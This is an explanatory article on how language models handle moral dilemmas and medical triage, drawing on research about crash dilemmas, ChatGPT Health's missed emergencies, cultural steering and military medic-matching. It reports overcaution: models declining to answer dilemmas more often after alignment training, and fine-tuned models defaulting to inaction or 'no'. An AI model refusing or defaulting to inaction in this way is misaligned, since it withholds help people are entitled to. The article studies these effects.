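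A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that it therefore tends to reproduce the most common patterns in that text. If most of the stories and arguments in its training data treat a child's death as worse than an old man's, "the child" becomes the most likely ending to the sentence "The car should save". No engineer chose that preference, and people who write little online hardly influenced it.

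The developer then adjusts the model to fit human ratings of its answers. Developers often describe the goal as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*). That goal doesn't determine whom a car should hit, and this training seems to have made many models avoid the question. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* that GPT-3, an early model, declined to answer 12.1% of the time, and that newer models declined much more often. Models would choose between people and pets, or between more and fewer lives, but avoided choices involving sensitive subjects such as gender.

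Some developers also train models to reason through written safety policies before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. These policies mainly cover which requests a model should refuse, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and rules of this kind don't help a model decide which patient should get the last ventilator.

Training on one subject can change a model's answers on another. Lu and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o on solutions to simple economic games. The first version's solutions maximised a player's own payoff, while the second's also gave weight to the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions answered that a self-driving car should save the greater number. But the self-interested version's answers showed less willingness to buy such a car if family members would be riding in it, much like those of the people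 Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed. The Kantian version's answers did not depend on who the passengers were. A company that trained a model to negotiate prices could therefore unintentionally change the model's advice about self-driving cars.

### Chatbots that send people to hospital, or don't

Language models are still mostly experimental in driving, and no company is known to let one choose whom to hit in a crash. A model that took even two seconds to answer would usually be too late. In medicine, however, people already ask chatbots whether they need to go to hospital.

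OpenAI released ChatGPT Health to the public in early 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on written cases and found that it recommended emergency care in only about 48% of clear emergencies. In some cases of impending respiratory failure, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) re-examined 576 of the cases to find out why it made such errors. It had missed about 33 of the 64 emergencies among them and had needlessly recommended hospital in about 10% of the other cases.

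The service might have failed to recognise the emergencies, or recognised them but set too high a threshold for acting. To find out which, Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, how likely each patient was to need emergency care. In a separate query, they asked what the patient should do. Comparing the two sets of answers shows the probability at which a model starts to recommend the hospital. As with the braking car, this threshold implies how much worse a missed emergency is taken to be than a needless visit. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is about 17%, and if it is ten times as bad, about 9%.

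The models in the main comparison were good at recognizing emergencies. Given a random emergency and a random other case, they rated the emergency as more likely to need urgent care at least 95% of the time. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. They conclude that much of the problem comes from leaving the priority between these two errors unstated.

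That is fairly convincing for the model but less so for the service, because OpenAI has not disclosed the service's instructions and the tested version is no longer available. The service also caught fewer emergencies than expected from GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same rate of needless referrals, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

The other models in the main comparison caught 94–100% of emergencies and sent 12–28% of the remaining patients to hospital. Their implied cost ratios differed, and a single model's ratio changed with how long it reasoned before answering. A hospital that switched to a cheaper setting could therefore unintentionally change how many emergencies it missed. Yamin and colleagues don't think one ratio is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably want different ones. Stating the desired ratio in the instructions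 mostly works. With reasoning switched on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely, while the Claude models moved toward it but not all the way.

### Crash dilemmas in 107 languages

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), an early test, gave crash dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all now long out of date. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. But where people's preferences were milder, the models tended to choose one side nearly every time.

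Small changes in presentation can also affect such results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. This criticism applies less to tests that vary the order and wording of their questions.

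Jin and colleagues took some of those precautions in MultiTP, a much larger test. They wrote 460 dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented each in both orders, for a total of 98,440 questions. To stop the 19 models from declining to answer, the researchers began each answer with words like "The car should save", so that the model only had to name a group.

For each of six contrasts, such as young against old, they compared how often the model spared the first group with how often people did. They then combined the six differences into one distance:

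distance = √(sum of the six squared differences)

A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and the worst possible score is √6, or about 2.45. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of about 0.245 on each contrast. Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6, all versions of Meta's Llama 3. GPT-4o mini was furthest from people because it tended to give all-or-nothing answers, such as always saving humans over pets. Agreement was no worse in languages with few speakers, which the researchers had not expected.

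This distance is hard to interpret, though. Moral Machine users spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. A model that always spared the young would be off by 0.255 on that contrast. A model that tossed a coin would be off by 0.245, and so would count as slightly closer to people even though it ignored age. GPT-4o mini's poor score may therefore be partly due to its consistency. The measure also compares only totals, so a model could match the 74.5% figure while sparing the young in the wrong dilemmas.

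Forcing a model to answer creates the same problem as in the original experiment. Most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted equal treatment when they could choose it, so a model's refusal to choose between a man and a woman may have been closer to public opinion than the answer the researchers made it give. Xu, Zhu and Yan found biases concerning protected attributes in all nine models they tested, over 50,400 trials, but the favoured groups depended on the model and the dilemma, so one model's biases can't be assumed to hold for others.

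### Larger models and the average person

Agreement with people does improve with size. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each faced 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto calculated a model's AMCE for all nine Moral Machine attributes and measured the distance D from the worldwide human values. It fell with model size S according to a power law:

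D ∝ S^(−0.10 ± 0.01)

A model's distance from people scales with its size to the power of −0.1, so a model ten times as large is about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounts for only half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50). Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among small models. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates, since their developers don't publish them.

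Takemoto describes this as a scaling law for moral judgement and suggests that larger models would be more reliable where ethical failures have serious consequences. The data show only that larger models reproduce an average answer more closely. Some of this agreement may come from text about the Moral Machine, whose results have been public since 2018. The average also includes preferences that a car may not lawfully act on. A car that obeyed German law would have an AMCE of zero for age, against 0.49 for people, so its obedience would count as an error on this measure. A larger model could therefore match public opinion more closely while moving further from the law.

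A worldwide average also hides differences between countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the World Values Survey, which asked people in 55 countries whether 19 things, such as divorce and euthanasia, are ever justifiable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance was 0.075 in the survey's scores but between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models' scores, so the models made countries look far more alike than they are. The models also failed to identify which issues divide countries most.

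These models were tiny, however, with fewer than a billion parameters, and one family dated from 2019. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of newer models, found that GPT-4o tracked the surveys much better. Larger models did not always do better, though. The correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.44 for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 0.04 for a Llama model with 70 billion.

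### A bias towards doing nothing

A language model is liable to give opposite advice on the same dilemma depending on how the question is worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The model is liable to answer "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help.

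In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found two separate biases in how models answer moral dilemmas. They first compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 474 participants, most models, unlike the participants, also leaned towards answering "no", whichever action it stood for. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

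Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed the biases and the version without fine-tuning did not. Fine-tuning is therefore the likely source, at least for that model. One plausible reason is that raters penalize a harmful suggestion more than a missed chance to help, but the comparison doesn't test that.

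*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer benchmark of 218 scenarios to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for a particular outcome. In one scenario, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, and you are asked whether you would give it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless you stop them, and you are asked whether you would. Someone who wants the deer to die quickly should answer "yes" and then "no". Answering "no" twice means choosing not to intervene, whatever happens to the deer.

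The eight models did this in 6% to 55% of scenarios. Larger models did it less than smaller ones in the same family. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, fell from 49% at 8 billion parameters to 11% at 70 billion. The scenarios exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Lee and colleagues selected them for moral conflict. The average rate was about 30% on these and 17% on a random selection. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias but sometimes produced a bias towards action instead.

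A model's tendency to leave things as they are makes it less reliable, and it also lets whoever sets the default make the decision. A hospital's software might send an ambulance unless the model cancels it, or send one only if the model requests it. If the model has this bias, the same patient could get an ambulance under the first setup but not the second.

### Steering a model towards a country

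If a model's leanings come from its training, a government or company might want to replace them with those of the people it serves. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, propose a way to do this without retraining the model. For each country, their method works as follows:

1. Write four descriptions, or personas, in the country's language. Three represent young, middle-aged and older residents, and the fourth represents the whole country. Their content comes from the World Values Survey.
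2. Give the model a dilemma under each persona and once without any. Each time, record a score for how strongly it favours one option over the other. Repeat this with the options swapped, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.
3. Average the four persona scores, and move the model's original score towards that average.
4. Search nearby for a score that no persona strongly opposes, counting a loss to one persona as worse than an equal gain to another. Run the search twice, and keep less of the adjustment the more the two results differ.
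5. Blend the result with a running average of earlier results for the same country.

In an invented example, the model alone gives sparing the young a score of 3, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts to a probability of 95%. If the personas give it scores of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, the average is 1 and the probability drops to 73%.

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested the method on seven models and 20 countries, with 310 MultiTP dilemmas for each country. The distance between the models' answers and people's answers fell by 10–24% for six of the models and by 3% for the smallest. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, had the best result, with its distance falling from 0.454 to 0.346. Describing the country's values in a prompt had almost no effect.

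Most of the improvement came from the personas and the running average. Step 4, which responds to disagreement, made the average result very slightly worse. The method also barely depended on having the right country's profile. Giving a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters the profile of a random or very different country increased the distance by at most 0.003, while the full method had reduced it by at least 0.07. A version with 14 billion parameters was more sensitive, with an increase of about 0.02. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from making answers less extreme, which this measure rewards, as it did with the coin toss.

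The running average would also be a poor way to decide what to do in a real emergency, although it helps to match a country's totals. It combines all six contrasts, and by the 310th dilemma it has 93% of the weight. Earlier answers, including some about dogs, would then mostly determine a choice between a child and a pensioner.

Dao-Sy and colleagues caution that "Alignment is not legitimacy". Matching a country's survey answers doesn't show that the majority ought to decide, and the people surveyed never agreed to govern a machine. In just over half of the dilemmas they checked, at least one of the four personas came out worse by the method's own scoring. They say nobody should use the method for decisions about individuals in health care, or infer a person's values from their nationality.

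### Matching a model to a medic

Another approach copies one chosen person instead of a population. In 2022, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme to find out when people would delegate battlefield triage to a machine. DARPA (2025) says the programme concerns difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, not tasks with a clear right answer.

Researchers first ask a medic how they would handle a series of such decisions, and use the answers to measure certain attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four:

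- **Merit focus** is how far someone's responsibility for the situation affects their priority as a patient.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far the medic favours patients connected to their own unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far the medic puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- **Search or stay** is whether the medic looks for more casualties or keeps treating the current ones.

A developer can then set a language model to match a medic's profile, for example by describing the attribute in a prompt. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, a 2024 study of the same idea, includes a scenario in which six casualties reach a field hospital at once. The medic could treat three and leave the rest to an inexperienced soldier. The researchers tested what a model did when they set it to avoid risk.

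McVay and colleagues tried the approach with 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each saw decisions from three AIs, one set to resemble them, one set to differ from them and one with no such setting, and rated their trust in each. People trusted a decision-maker more if it decided as they did, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity explained about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between the matched AI and the one without a setting, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. These results are compatible because a forced choice doesn't show how strong a preference is.

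British scientists ran similar trials in October 2025 that also covered how long and how well a patient might live. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. Dstl has described the trials but not their results.

One advantage of copying a known medic rather than a country is that other people can question or retrain the medic, or refuse to use their profile. But the trials measure whether medics trust a machine that shares their priorities, and a medic with bad priorities may trust a machine that shares them. The order in which two soldiers with the same wounds are treated could also depend on whose profile the army had installed, and neither soldier would have had a say. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can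 justify treating one wounded soldier before another. An AI that copied a medic with a strong focus on merit or affiliation might therefore repeat that medic's violations of this rule.

The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to delegate decisions with the human "off the loop", according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the companies building the systems. The machine could then leave someone untreated while the medic whose profile it used was miles away, and it is unclear whether that medic, the commander or the developer would be responsible.

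### From answers to actions

All of these methods start from answers to questions, and it is uncertain how well those answers predict what a system would do. There is some evidence for people from In the Moment, where McVay and colleagues report that medics' answers predicted the order in which they treated and evacuated casualties in a virtual-reality simulation. The casualties were not real, but the medics had to move around and respond to threats rather than only answer questions.

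The evidence for language models is weaker. Jin and colleagues gave two Llama models five rewordings of each dilemma, and in about a quarter of cases at most three of the five versions produced the same answer. A model that controlled a car would also have to work from uncertain detections, and other software might overrule it. In the triage study, ChatGPT Health's advice didn't match GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities, which suggests that researchers can't infer a product's behaviour just by questioning the model inside it.

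A better test would run the whole product. For triage, an independent team could replay old emergency calls, with the details arriving in their original order, and compare the system's advice with what later happened to each patient. The team could also repeat some calls with only the patient's age or sex changed. For driving, engineers could put the model in a simulator, with realistic sensor errors and a deadline for each decision, and check whether it brakes and swerves as its questionnaire answers suggest.
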